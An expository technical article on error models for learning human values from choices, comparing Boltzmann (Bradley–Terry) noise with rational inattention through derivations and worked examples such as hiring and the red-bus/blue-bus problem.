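# Rational inattention as a model of human error for value learning

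## Learning values from people who make mistakes

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person values from their choices, demonstrations or judgements, so that a machine can act on it. Services that decide which posts to show a user rely on some version of it, as do chatbots trained on people's ratings. But people make mistakes. They misread, give in to temptation, or never look closely at their options. So the machine needs an error model, an assumption that links what a person values to what the person does. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often and otherwise err at random. Rational inattention, a theory from economics, instead holds that people err because learning about their options takes effort, and they spend that effort where they expect it to be worthwhile.

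### Demonstrations and comparisons

The machine tries to learn a person's reward, a number for how good an outcome is by that person's own standard. (Economists say utility or payoff.) One way to learn it is to watch the person act. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The problem is still called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which goes from rewards to behaviour.

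In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) inferred what taxi drivers value in a route from twelve weeks of GPS traces, covering over 100,000 miles driven by 25 cab drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns, and assumed that a driver's reward for a route is a weighted sum of those counts. To estimate the weights, the algorithm starts from a guess, works out which routes drivers with those weights would tend to take, compares the counts on those routes with the counts in the data, and adjusts the weights until the two match. On 7,403 trips that were not used to fit the weights, the predicted route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the real one. A model that assumed drivers take the fastest route averaged 72%, so the drivers apparently cared about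 something besides speed.

When a task is hard to demonstrate, it is easier to ask people which of two attempts they like better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. A neural network, the reward model, learned to score clips so that its scores predicted the answers, while an agent learned to behave in ways that scored well. About an hour of answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that had no obvious formula.

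Reinforcement learning from human feedback applies the same method to language models. Labelers compare two responses to one prompt, and a reward model trained on their choices guides further training. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma; the other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check the latest sources. The user preferred the second answer. The reward model's training data include only that preference, not whether the user knew the answer, looked it up, or just liked the longer reply.

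### What happens without an error model

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) explain in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that if a machine assumes people never err, it treats every choice as a hard constraint, under which the chosen option has at least as much reward as any other on offer. Each comparison divides the set of candidate reward functions in two and permanently rules out one part. If the person chose by mistake, that part may include the true reward function.

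Suppose a person compares A with B a hundred times and picks A 73 times. If a machine treats every choice as correct, those 73 choices imply that A is at least as good as B, and the other 27 imply that B is at least as good as A. Both can be true only if A and B are equally good, so the machine infers that the person is indifferent, even though they chose A almost three times as often as B. Similarly, if a driver demonstrating a route misses an exit and loops back through side streets, the machine infers that the driver prefers side streets.

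One might hope to learn the pattern of errors from the same data as the values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this cannot work without further assumptions. They split behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", the rule that turns rewards into actions, and show that for any behaviour and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects the two. Several absurd readings fit a person's behaviour perfectly:

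- the person is fully rational, and values doing exactly what he or she did in each situation;
- the person is perfectly anti-rational, and tries to minimise the reward;
- the person values nothing, and follows a fixed rule.

More observations of the same kind don't help, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the person's behavior. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the absurd readings are among the simplest available, and that the reading most of us would call sensible is more complicated. This part of their argument is less formal, since it depends on what a reasonable programming language can express briefly.

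The theorem is so damaging because it allows any planner. Restricting the planners to a narrow family can make the reward recoverable, up to some harmless ambiguity. But the restriction has to be based on something other than the choices, and if it is wrong, the recovered reward may be wrong too.

### Boltzmann choice

The standard restriction is Boltzmann choice, also called the logit model. A person who faces options 1 to n, with rewards r(1) to r(n), picks option i with probability

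P(i) = exp(β r(i)) / [exp(β r(1)) + … + exp(β r(n))].

The rationality parameter β says how strongly choice follows reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows towards infinity the person always picks the best option, which brings back the hard constraints above. With only two options the formula reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(A) − r(B)])),

and this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Chess players know a close relative in the Elo system, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, treats Bradley–Terry as the canonical basis for a reward model.

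A learner can infer rewards from choices by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the log odds of choosing A over B equal β times the reward gap. For the person who picks A 73% of the time, the odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. The natural logarithm of that is about 1, so the reward gap is about 1/β. The 27 choices of B, which contradicted the assumption that the person makes no errors, are now evidence of how much better A is.

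The data determine only the product of β and the reward gap. A person with β = 1 and a gap of 1 behaves the same as a person with β = 4 and a gap of 1/4. Practitioners usually set β to 1 and let the rewards take whatever scale results. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves behavior unchanged, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues stress.

The model makes one testable prediction, which is that log odds add up. If a person picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each preference has log odds of about 1. The log odds of picking A over C should then be about 2, so the person should pick A over C 88% of the time. A reliable departure from 88% would count against the model.

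Real labels look about this noisy, although the comparison depends on why people disagree. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that two labelers comparing summaries agreed 72% of the time in the training data, and two researchers agreed 73% of the time. If both people err independently at the same fixed rate, 73% agreement implies that each picks the better summary about 84% of the time, for log odds of roughly 1.65. If they disagree because their tastes differ, this calculation doesn't apply.

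Small changes to the error model can greatly change the inferred gap. Christiano and colleagues added to the plain formula a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that human error doesn't fall to zero even when one clip is far better. Under their version, the 73% choice rate implies a gap of 1.13/β, only slightly larger than the original 1/β. But if someone picks A 94% of the time, the inferred gap is 2.75/β under the plain formula and about 4.5/β under theirs, an increase of over 60%.

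### Where the formula comes from

Why this formula and not some other increasing function of reward? Researchers usually give one of three justifications.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived Boltzmann choice in 1959 from an axiom about choice frequencies, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Roughly, the odds of picking A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) state the axiom exactly in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*: the probability of choosing A from a large menu equals the probability of choosing A from a smaller menu within it, times the probability that the choice from the large menu falls in the smaller one. Given the axiom, every option has a positive strength v, and people choose each option with probability proportional to its strength. Writing v as exp(β r) gives Boltzmann choice. The most important assumption for value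 learning, which the axiom does not imply, is that the logarithm of v measures how good an option is for the person.

The axiom also fails in some simple cases. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, uses the example of a bicycle and a pony, between which people split evenly. If a second bicycle is added that differs only in colour, presumably half the people still choose the pony and a quarter choose each bicycle, but Luce's formula gives each option a third. This is a concern for learning from demonstrations, because a road network, for example, contains many near-copies of the same route. Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem because the axiom imposes no constraint when there are only two options. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm explain that a separate condition, Luce's Product Rule, constrains choices between pairs by requiring that log odds add up.

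Random utility models place the noise inside the person's head. At the moment of choice, each option gets a score equal to its reward plus a random disturbance, and the person chooses the option with the highest score. If the disturbances are normally distributed, this gives the probit model, which goes back to Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. McFadden reports that independent, identically distributed disturbances yield Luce's formula if and only if they follow the extreme-value distribution now called Gumbel (he calls it Weibull), in which the probability of a disturbance below y is exp(−exp(−y)). The larger the spread of the disturbances, the smaller β. It is hard to see why the noise in anyone's head should have this exact shape, and McFadden acknowledges that much of the appeal is computational.

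He also points out that the same mathematics describes an observer drawing someone at random from a population that never errs but has varied tastes. This makes value learning harder, because when 27% of a group of labelers pick B, you can't tell whether they made a mistake or just like B, even if the model fits the data well.

The third justification concerns what the observer doesn't know more than how the person thinks. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the observer picks the most spread-out distribution that agrees with what is known. Ziebart and colleagues require only that the predicted routes match the drivers' average counts. Jeon and colleagues require the person's average reward to fall short of the best available by a fixed amount ε. Maximising entropy under that constraint again gives Boltzmann choice, in which the log probability of each option is a constant plus β times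 its reward, and a larger ε gives a smaller β. They present this as a model of satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. The match is rather loose, because Boltzmann choice gives even the worst option some probability, while someone who takes any option above a threshold never picks one below it. The derivation also relies on the claim that the average shortfall is all the observer knows. If the observer also knows that people make more mistakes on long, technical answers, the derivation omits that information.

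### Mistakes with a pattern

None of these derivations shows that people's errors are random noise, and users of the formula don't always claim that they are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls Bradley–Terry a local approximation to a complex feedback process. Treating errors as noise causes problems when people repeat the same error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) mentions a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A noise model can predict this person's behaviour very well but get their values wrong, because it treats anything people do consistently as something they want.

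They also built a small example in which a simulated diner goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation infers that the diner prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model allows for hyperbolic discounting, an extra pull towards whatever is available right now, so it can explain the donut visits as the diner giving in when the route passes close to the shop. It infers a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café. That is not much better than a coin flip, but it reverses the first model's conclusion using the same three observations.

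Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that adding biases to the model one at a time would ever produce a complete list, and learning the biases from data runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models in which people use limited time and thought about as well as they can, so that a single principle accounts for many errors. Rational inattention is one such theory, in which the limit is the cost of information. A version of it also yields logit choice probabilities, as the standard model does.

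This leaves open whether costly attention predicts people's mistakes better than Boltzmann noise does, and whether a machine that assumes costly attention infers different values than one that assumes Boltzmann noise. Costly attention could predict mistakes better without changing the inferred values, because two error models can disagree about how often people make mistakes and still agree about which option is better, and by how much.

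## Rational inattention: choosing how much to find out

Rational inattention began in macroeconomics as a way to explain why households and firms react slowly and somewhat erratically to news they could easily look up. The economist Christopher Sims proposed that the cause is people's limited capacity to process information. *Implications of rational inattention* (2003) models a decision maker as a communication channel with limited capacity, like a modem that can carry only so many bits per second. Facts can affect the person's actions only through that channel.

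Someone with limited capacity to process information has to choose what to know. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, criticised economists who fixed the shape of people's uncertainty in advance, usually as a bell curve. In his theory, people choose both the shape and the amount of their remaining uncertainty. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in their review *Rational Inattention*, give the example of a bank balance. If an overdraft brings high fees, the account holder may read a negative balance closely and barely glance at a positive one.

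Sims mostly studied choices of quantities, such as how much to save. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied his idea to picking one option from a list, the kind of choice the Boltzmann formula describes. They found that, under Sims's assumptions, a person does best by choosing according to a modified Boltzmann formula with one extra weight for each option.

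### Entropy and mutual information

The model needs a measure of how much a person finds out. Entropy measures how uncertain a set of beliefs is. If someone gives probability p(s) to each possible state s, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s),

where the sum runs over the states. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat; one bit is about 0.69 nats. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Certainty has an entropy of zero.

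Mutual information is the amount by which a person expects a signal to reduce entropy. Suppose an employer thinks an applicant is equally likely to be good or bad, so the entropy is 1 bit. An interview gives the right verdict three times in four. Whatever the verdict, the employer is then 75% sure of it, which leaves 0.81 bits of entropy, so the interview carries 0.19 bits. An interview that was right nine times in ten would carry 0.53 bits, and an infallible one would carry the full bit.

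Improving accuracy takes more information as the person approaches certainty. Going from a coin flip to 75% accuracy halves the error rate and takes less than a fifth of a bit, while going from 90% to 100% takes almost half a bit. If every bit takes the same effort to acquire, the person will usually stop short of certainty and therefore make mistakes.

### The model

A person knows which options they can choose from. The state s is the set of facts that determine how good each option is, and option i gives reward r(i, s) in state s. The person doesn't know the state but has a prior, which gives each state a probability π(s).

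Before choosing, the person can get a signal, which is any message whose probability depends on the state. In an example from Dean (2022), *Rational Inattention Lecture 1*, a lecturer surveys a class of twelve about a new course, which is equally likely to be good or bad. On average, two thirds of students like a good course and one third like a bad one. The survey can return any number of likes from 0 to 12, so there are thirteen possible signals, and high numbers are more likely if the course is good. The lecturer uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior and the signal into a posterior, and picks the option with the highest expected reward under it.

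Older models of information gathering would give the lecturer this survey, or a short menu of surveys, and ask whether to run one. Under rational inattention the lecturer can design any signal at all, precise about some states and vague about others. The only restraint is its price. The person picks the signal that maximises

expected reward − λ × mutual information between signal and state,

where λ, the information cost, is the reward given up per unit of information.

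### From signals to choice probabilities

The set of all possible signals is enormous, but Matějka and McKay simplify the problem by proving that the person never needs more than one signal per option. If two signals lead to the same choice, the person has spent attention telling them apart without using the difference.

In the survey example, suppose the lecturer will keep the course if it is more likely good than bad, drop it if it is more likely bad, and toss a coin if exactly six students like it. The full count carries about 0.60 bits of information about the course's quality. A message that said only "keep" or "drop", chosen by the same rule, would carry 0.46 bits and lead to the same decisions, so a rationally inattentive lecturer would prefer it.

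Since each signal now amounts to a recommendation to pick a particular option, the signals drop out of the problem. What remains is P(i | s), the probability of picking option i in state s. Averaging it over states with the prior gives the default weight,

d(i) = Σ π(s) P(i | s),

which is the overall frequency with which the person picks option i. In these terms the person maximises

Σ π(s) Σ P(i | s) × { r(i, s) − λ ln[P(i | s) / d(i)] },

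where the outer sum runs over states and the inner one over options. The logarithm is the charge for information. Someone who picks option i equally often in every state has P(i | s) = d(i), so the charge is zero, as it should be for a person whose choices don't respond to the facts. The charge grows as choices in particular states move away from the default.

To find the best probabilities, consider moving a little probability from one option to another within a single state. At the optimum this can't help, so every option the person sometimes picks must offer the same reward net of the charge at the margin:

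r(i, s) − λ ln[P(i | s) / d(i)] = m(s).

Here m(s) is a number that depends on the state but not on the option. (Changing P(i | s) also changes d(i), but the extra terms cancel.) Rearranging shows that P(i | s) is proportional to d(i) exp(r(i, s)/λ). The probabilities in each state have to add up to 1, which gives the theorem of Matějka and McKay:

P(i | s) = d(i) exp(r(i, s)/λ) / Σ d(j) exp(r(j, s)/λ),

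with the sum in the denominator running over all options j.

This is Boltzmann choice with 1/λ in place of β, except that each option's term is multiplied by its default weight. For two options A and B, the log odds of picking A are

[r(A, s) − r(B, s)]/λ + ln[d(A)/d(B)].

Plain Boltzmann choice has only the first term. The second term acts like a bonus for whichever option the person tends to favour, and it does not depend on the true state.

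The bonus disappears when the options look alike beforehand, meaning that swapping their labels would leave the prior unchanged. All the default weights are then equal, and the formula reduces to ordinary Boltzmann choice. This gives Boltzmann choice another justification, alongside those from Luce, random utility and maximum entropy, and it needs no Gumbel noise. But the exact exponential form comes from assuming that the penalty for gathering information is measured by mutual information, and Matějka and McKay acknowledge that their results depend crucially on this assumption.

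### What fixes the default weights

The default weights are not free parameters that a researcher can set at will. They follow from the prior, the rewards and λ. The choice probabilities depend on the default weights, and averaging those probabilities over states has to give the default weights back. Dividing that requirement by d(i) gives the normalization condition,

Σ π(s) exp(r(i, s)/λ) / Z(s) = 1 for every option with d(i) > 0,

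where Z(s) is the denominator of the choice formula. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, describes the best default weights as "somewhat mysterious", because they usually have no closed formula and may not be unique. Once they are known, the rest of the solution follows at once.

The weights also shift with anything the person can see without effort. *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) allows for this by letting the prior depend on what the chooser already knows, such as the price of each option. A shopper who sees a high price may give a product little default weight before reading anything else about it.

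### A safe option and a risky one

The smallest interesting case has two options. The safe one always pays 0.5. The risky one pays 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and the prior probability that it is good is g. The information cost λ is 0.5. Maćkowiak and colleagues present a problem of this kind as hiring, where the risky option is hiring an applicant and the safe one is turning the applicant away.

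With λ = 0.5, the term exp(reward/λ) is e² ≈ 7.39 for a good risky option, e ≈ 2.72 for the safe option and 1 for a bad risky option. Write d for the default weight of the risky option, so that the safe option has 1 − d. The normalization condition for the risky option is

g e² / [d e² + (1 − d) e] + (1 − g) / [d + (1 − d) e] = 1,

and for the safe option it is

g e / [d e² + (1 − d) e] + (1 − g) e / [d + (1 − d) e] = 1.

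Subtracting one from the other and cancelling common factors leaves

g / [1 + d(e − 1)] = (1 − g) / [e − d(e − 1)],

and solving for d gives

d = (g e − (1 − g)) / (e − 1).

This is a valid probability when g lies between 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.269 and e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731. At g = 0.4 it equals 0.284. With that value, the choice formula gives a 51.8% chance that the person picks the risky option when it is good and a 12.7% chance when it is bad. As a check, 0.4 × 51.8% + 0.6 × 12.7% comes to 28.4%, which matches the default weight.

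The same steps give the results for other priors:

| Prior chance that the risky option is good | Default weight of the risky option | Picks it when good | Picks it when bad | Information acquired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.067 | 16.4% | 2.6% | 0.04 bits |
| 0.4 | 0.284 | 51.8% | 12.7% | 0.13 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.16 bits |
| 0.6 | 0.716 | 87.3% | 48.2% | 0.13 bits |
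| 0.7 | 0.933 | 97.4% | 83.6% | 0.04 bits |
| 0.8 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

At g = 0.5 the two default weights are equal, so the percentages are those of plain Boltzmann choice with β = 2. At other values of g, the prior shifts them. An employer who has heard mediocre things about a group of applicants (g = 0.4) hires 52% of the good ones, while one with the same standards and information cost who expects better (g = 0.6) hires 87%. In terms of log odds, the employer at g = 0.4 acts as though the applicant's reward were 0.46 lower than it is, which almost cancels a good applicant's 0.5 advantage over the alternative.

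At g = 0.4, a brief look is slightly better than not looking. Someone who doesn't look takes the safe option and gets 0.5. Finding out for certain would raise the expected reward to 0.7, but subtracting the information cost of 0.34 would leave 0.36. The brief look in the table raises the expected reward to about 0.566 at an information cost of about 0.045, leaving 0.52, and no other signal does better.

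By Bayes' rule, a person who picks the risky option is 73.1% sure that it is good, and one who picks the safe option still gives the risky one a 26.9% chance of being good. These two figures are the same for every prior between 0.269 and 0.731, so a higher prior within that range only makes the person reach the 73.1% belief more often.

For longer lists, algebra soon becomes impractical, but a computer can find the weights iteratively. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, from information theory, starts with a guess at the default weights, calculates the choice probabilities, averages them over states, and uses the averages as the next guess. For the risky option at g = 0.4, a first guess of 0.5 leads to 0.454, then 0.418, then 0.390, and eventually 0.284.

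### Options that are never considered

When g is 0.269 or less, the person never picks the risky option, even when it is good. Plain Boltzmann choice can't produce this, because it gives every option a nonzero probability at any finite β. In Matějka and McKay's formula, an option with zero default weight has zero probability in every state, however large its reward.

Before taking the risky option, the person wants to be 73.1% sure of it. Posteriors must average to the prior, so a signal that sometimes raises the belief to 0.731 must at other times lower it. With a prior of 0.4, the signal can move the belief to either 0.731 or 0.269. With a prior of 0.2, it would sometimes have to lower the belief below 0.269, and such a signal takes more attention than the occasional good pick justifies. So the person takes the safe option without looking. By the same reasoning, a person with a prior above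 0.731 takes the risky option without looking.

*Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) turned this into a general test. The sum in the normalization condition must equal 1 for options the person sometimes picks and be no more than 1 for options they never pick. The sum measures what a little extra default weight on an option would be worth, so a value above 1 means that the person is wrong to ignore it. Suppose someone always takes the safe option. The sum for the risky option is then (g e² + 1 − g)/e. At g = 0.2 this is 0.84, so the person is right to ignore the risky option, but at g = 0.4 it is 1.31, so ignoring it is a mistake.

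The test for ignored options is essential. Dean (2022) points out in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2* that always picking the same option satisfies the equality condition, whatever that option is, because the condition doesn't cover the options left out.

Dean also works through a search problem in which exactly one option on a list is good. Suppose four flats have prior chances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of being the good one, which is worth 1, while the others are worth 0. If each unit of information lowers the person's payoff by λ = 1, his formulas give default weights of 0.64, 0.33, 0.03 and 0. The third flat has a one in five chance of being the good one, but the person picks it only 3% of the time, and never picks the fourth. The person would consider only the top two flats at λ = 2 and all four at λ = 0.5, though the last would have a weight of less than 1%.

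Economists call the options with positive weight the consideration set. Under rational inattention, people know about the options outside this set but have judged, from the prior alone, that they aren't worth investigating. In many other models of consideration sets, people overlook an option because they fail to notice it.

### What the cost of information measures

Shannon cost can be interpreted as the effort of asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose the state is A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4, and C and D with probability 1/8 each. The best plan is to ask "Is it A?", then if necessary "Is it B?", then "Is it C?". This takes one question half the time, two a quarter of the time, and three otherwise, for an average of 1.75 questions. The entropy is also 1.75 bits. If each question takes the same effort, the expected effort is proportional to the fall in entropy.

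In the safe-or-risky example, the model subtracts λ ln 2, or about 0.35, from the reward for a question that settles the matter outright. Even at g = 0.5, where the answer is most useful, it would raise the expected reward by only 0.25. The person therefore gets the information of only a fraction of a question, which sounds odd for a single decision but makes more sense over many. The supporting theorem in information theory concerns long runs of similar choices, with the messages about all of them coded together as efficiently as possible. At 0.13 bits per choice, a hundred applicants would take roughly 13 yes-or-no questions, put to someone who knows them all and can answer questions about any combination of them.

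That picture is idealised, and it depends on being able to ask any question. Maćkowiak and colleagues think it fits best where information is plentiful and well organised, as with structured CVs or online financial data. Sims distinguished between using freely available information and creating new information. He imagined the head of a drug company who could approve a clinical trial, approve a focus group on packaging, or step outside to see whether it is raining. If each has two equally likely answers, each yields exactly one bit, but treating them as equally costly would be unhelpful. Shannon cost also ignores how similar two states look, which is one reason researchers have tried other cost functions.

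Sims's 2003 model sets a fixed capacity, a limit on mutual information, instead of subtracting a penalty for each bit. The person has no reason to leave any capacity unused as long as more information would help. For a single decision, both versions give the same formula, but in the capacity version λ is what a little more capacity would be worth. Their predictions differ when the decision changes. Suppose all the rewards in the safe-or-risky example double while g stays at 0.4. With a penalty per bit, the person now gathers more information and picks the risky option 81% of the time when it is good and 7% when it is bad. With a fixed capacity of 0.13 bits, the person can't gather more, so the figures stay at 52% and 13%.

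A fixed capacity also links otherwise unrelated decisions. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a model of financial contagion in which trouble in one market draws investors' attention away from a healthy one. With a constant price per bit, the two markets would not affect each other. Most recent work assumes a constant price, partly because it lets people decide how much to learn as well as what to learn about. Human attention may fall somewhere between the two assumptions, since tired people probably find each extra bit harder than the last.

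### What "rational" means here

"Rational" here means that people decide what to learn as well as they can, given the effort it takes, and then make the best choice given what they have learned. The theory doesn't require anyone's values to be sensible. It also allows frequent mistakes, so an employer who turns away 48% of good applicants, as at g = 0.4, still counts as fully rational.

One objection is that finding the best signal is harder than the original choice, yet the theory ignores the effort of finding it. Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that rational inattention is an "as-if" model. People behave roughly as though they had solved the problem, because they have faced similar decisions many times and learned where to look. A manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines matter. A driver knows where to look for road signs, but has no time to work out which information would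 be most useful if the car in front bursts a tyre and spins. Maćkowiak and colleagues therefore expect the theory to work best for repeated decisions and worst for new, hurried ones. That seems a fair defence, but it concedes that the theory works less well for many of the decisions in which people err badly.

The theory does not require the prior to be right either. Suppose that 60% of applicants are good but an employer believes that only 25% are. The employer rejects everyone without reading any CVs and gets 0.5 per vacancy. An employer with the correct prior would get about 0.62, net of the cost of information. The first employer's mistake is also hard to correct, because an employer who never looks at applicants or hires any gets no evidence that the belief is wrong.

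## When costly attention and Boltzmann noise predict different mistakes

Boltzmann choice and rational inattention are versions of the same formula. Give each option i a weight q(i) that does not depend on the true state. The probability of picking option i in state s is then

P(i | s) = q(i) exp(r(i, s)/λ) / Σ q(j) exp(r(j, s)/λ),

with the sum running over all options j. If every option has the same weight, the weights cancel and leave Boltzmann choice with β = 1/λ. If the person sets the weights as well as possible given the prior and the rewards, they are the default weights of rational inattention.

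There is also a version in between, in which the weights differ but stay fixed. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derived it from an analogy with physics. In their account, q describes what a person would do without thinking, and thinking shifts the probabilities towards better options. They assume that the effort of a shift depends only on the probabilities involved, that the efforts of successive steps add up, and that effort and probability always rank events consistently. Only a logarithm satisfies all of this, so the person maximises

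expected reward − λ Σ P(i) ln[P(i)/q(i)].

They illustrate this with someone who draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number. More draws bring the result closer to the maximum, and the number of draws corresponds to β. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this theory among the usual justifications for Boltzmann choice. But Cundy and Filan (2018) note in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it yields the plain Boltzmann formula only for a person who starts out indifferent between the options.

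Ortega and Braun's q describes the person's habits of action, not their beliefs about the state. Rational inattention in effect lets the person choose the habit. With a fixed habit, the average penalty over all states is λ times the mutual information, plus λ Σ d(i) ln[d(i)/q(i)], where d(i) is how often the person picks option i overall. The second term penalises overall frequencies that differ from the habit, and is zero when q = d.

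*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) connects the two cases by setting q(i) proportional to φ(i)^η d(i)^(1−η). Here φ(i) is how often the person comes across option i, for example because of its shelf space, and η runs from 0 (rational inattention) to 1 (fixed weights).

### Why one environment is not enough

The two models make the same predictions when the options look alike beforehand, so an experimenter could raise or lower every option's chance of being good by the same amount and still find no difference between the models.

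The models can also match when the options look different. In the safe-or-risky example with g = 0.4, a Boltzmann chooser with β = 2 picks the risky option 73.1% of the time when it is good and 26.9% when it is bad. A rationally inattentive person with λ = 0.5 would choose it at the same rates if it were worth 1.093 to them when good and 0.093 when bad. The extra 0.093 offsets the option's lower default weight. An experimenter who set the rewards could tell these two people apart, but a value learner couldn't, because it has to infer the rewards.

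Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that this match extends well beyond the Boltzmann formula. For any random utility model whose noise meets some mild conditions, some information cost gives the same choice probabilities once each option's reward is shifted by a constant. Correlated noise corresponds to a cost under which learning about one option also informs the person about similar ones. For instance, a shopper who looks at one vegetable learns something about how fresh the others are.

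In one example, five options have values drawn independently from the same range. Under Shannon cost, the person picks each option 20% of the time and finds the best one 28% of the time. If the cost instead treats three options as one related group and the other two as another, the person picks each of the three 22% of the time and each of the two 17%, and finds the best option 35% of the time. So the plain Boltzmann formula depends on Shannon cost even when the options look alike beforehand.

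According to the published version, *Discrete choice and rational inattention* (2020), the match holds for one given prior. The prior enters the random utility model as a set of constants, and the model doesn't specify how they should change when the prior does. So when rewards are unknown, a researcher can't use records from a single environment, however many there are, to determine whether people's errors come from noise or from costly attention. The researcher has to change what people expect or which options they have. Similarly, Wang (2026) says in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* that Shannon cost is distinguished from more general information costs by how learning responds to new priors and to new descriptions of the same uncertainty.

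### Expectations and rewards in other states

Under Boltzmann noise on the true reward, the probability of each choice depends only on what the options are actually worth, while under rational inattention it also depends on how likely the chooser thought each possible value was beforehand. For example, the earlier employer with λ = 0.5 hired 52% of good applicants when 40% of applicants were good, and 87% when 60% were.

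Under rational inattention, the error rate in one state also depends on the rewards in other states. Suppose half the applicants are good and the employer hires 73% of the good ones. If a bad hire then yields −0.5 instead of 0, a Boltzmann chooser would still hire 73% of the good applicants, because the rewards for hiring or rejecting them haven't changed. The rationally inattentive employer hires only 52% of them, because bad hires now do more damage and the employer demands better evidence before hiring anyone.

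Improvements that people know about in advance have an especially large effect under rational inattention. In the earlier example, 40% of applicants are good and a bad hire yields 0. If the employer knows that every applicant is now worth 0.1 more, say because of a hiring subsidy, the log odds of hiring rise by 0.2 for a Boltzmann chooser with β = 2. For a rationally inattentive employer they rise by about 1.0, and the share of good applicants hired goes from 52% to 74%. Most of this larger increase comes from the default weight. If one applicant were unexpectedly worth 0.1 more, the log odds would rise by 0.2 in both models.

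Matějka and McKay prove that raising an option's payoff in one state never makes a rationally inattentive person less likely to pick it. It can make people less likely to pick the option if they can't choose their signal. In their counterexample, a person sees a noisy reading of an option's payoff, which also gives information about the state. Raising the payoff in the worse state makes it equal in both states, so the reading no longer reveals anything about the state, and the person always picks the other option.

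The models also differ on whether people make good use of what they know. If only 20% of applicants are good, a Boltzmann chooser with β = 2 still hires 73% of the good ones and 27% of the bad ones. Only 40% of the people hired are good, so the average hire is worth 0.40, and the employer would do better to take the safe 0.5 every time. A rationally inattentive person never makes this mistake, because any option they pick must be the best one on average across the occasions when they pick it. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, note that this holds for any model in which people use their information optimally, however they got it.

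### Red bus, blue bus and train

McFadden's bicycle-and-pony example is a version of an objection by the economist Gérard Debreu, now usually told with buses. Suppose a traveller can take a train or a red bus. Each is equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0), independently of the other, and the traveller has to make an effort to find out how fast each one is. On days when the two are equally fast, both models predict that the traveller takes the bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, which the traveller knows is always exactly as fast as the red one.

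With β = 2 and λ = 0.5, the chance that the traveller takes either bus is now:

| | Boltzmann choice | Rational inattention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buses and train equally fast | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Buses fast, train slow | 93.7% | 88.1% |
| Buses slow, train fast | 21.3% | 11.9% |

The first row would be the same for any finite β or any positive λ. Boltzmann choice gives each of three equal options a probability of one third, so the two buses together get two thirds. Matějka and McKay prove that under rational inattention, duplicates share the probability the original had alone. The theory doesn't determine how the two buses divide that probability, since the traveller has no reason to prefer either colour.

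This result depends on the traveller knowing that the buses are the same. If all three options looked alike beforehand, rational inattention would also predict a one-third chance of choosing each on days when they were equally fast.

The models can disagree even when no two options are exact duplicates. In Matějka and McKay's own version, the train is worth 0.5 for certain, and the speeds of the two buses may be correlated. When the buses are always opposites, one of them is always fast, so the traveller never takes the train. With λ = 0.4, the rationally inattentive traveller also never takes it at any correlation below about −0.31. At that correlation, both buses are slow on 17% of days, which makes the train the best option. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 2.5 would take the train on 64% of those days.

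Rational inattention also rules out choosing any option that the person knows is worse than another in every state. If the blue bus were always worth 0.1 less than the red one, a Boltzmann chooser with β = 2 would still choose it for 45% of bus trips. Under Engh's rule, whenever η is above zero, people sometimes end up with such options because telling the options apart takes effort.

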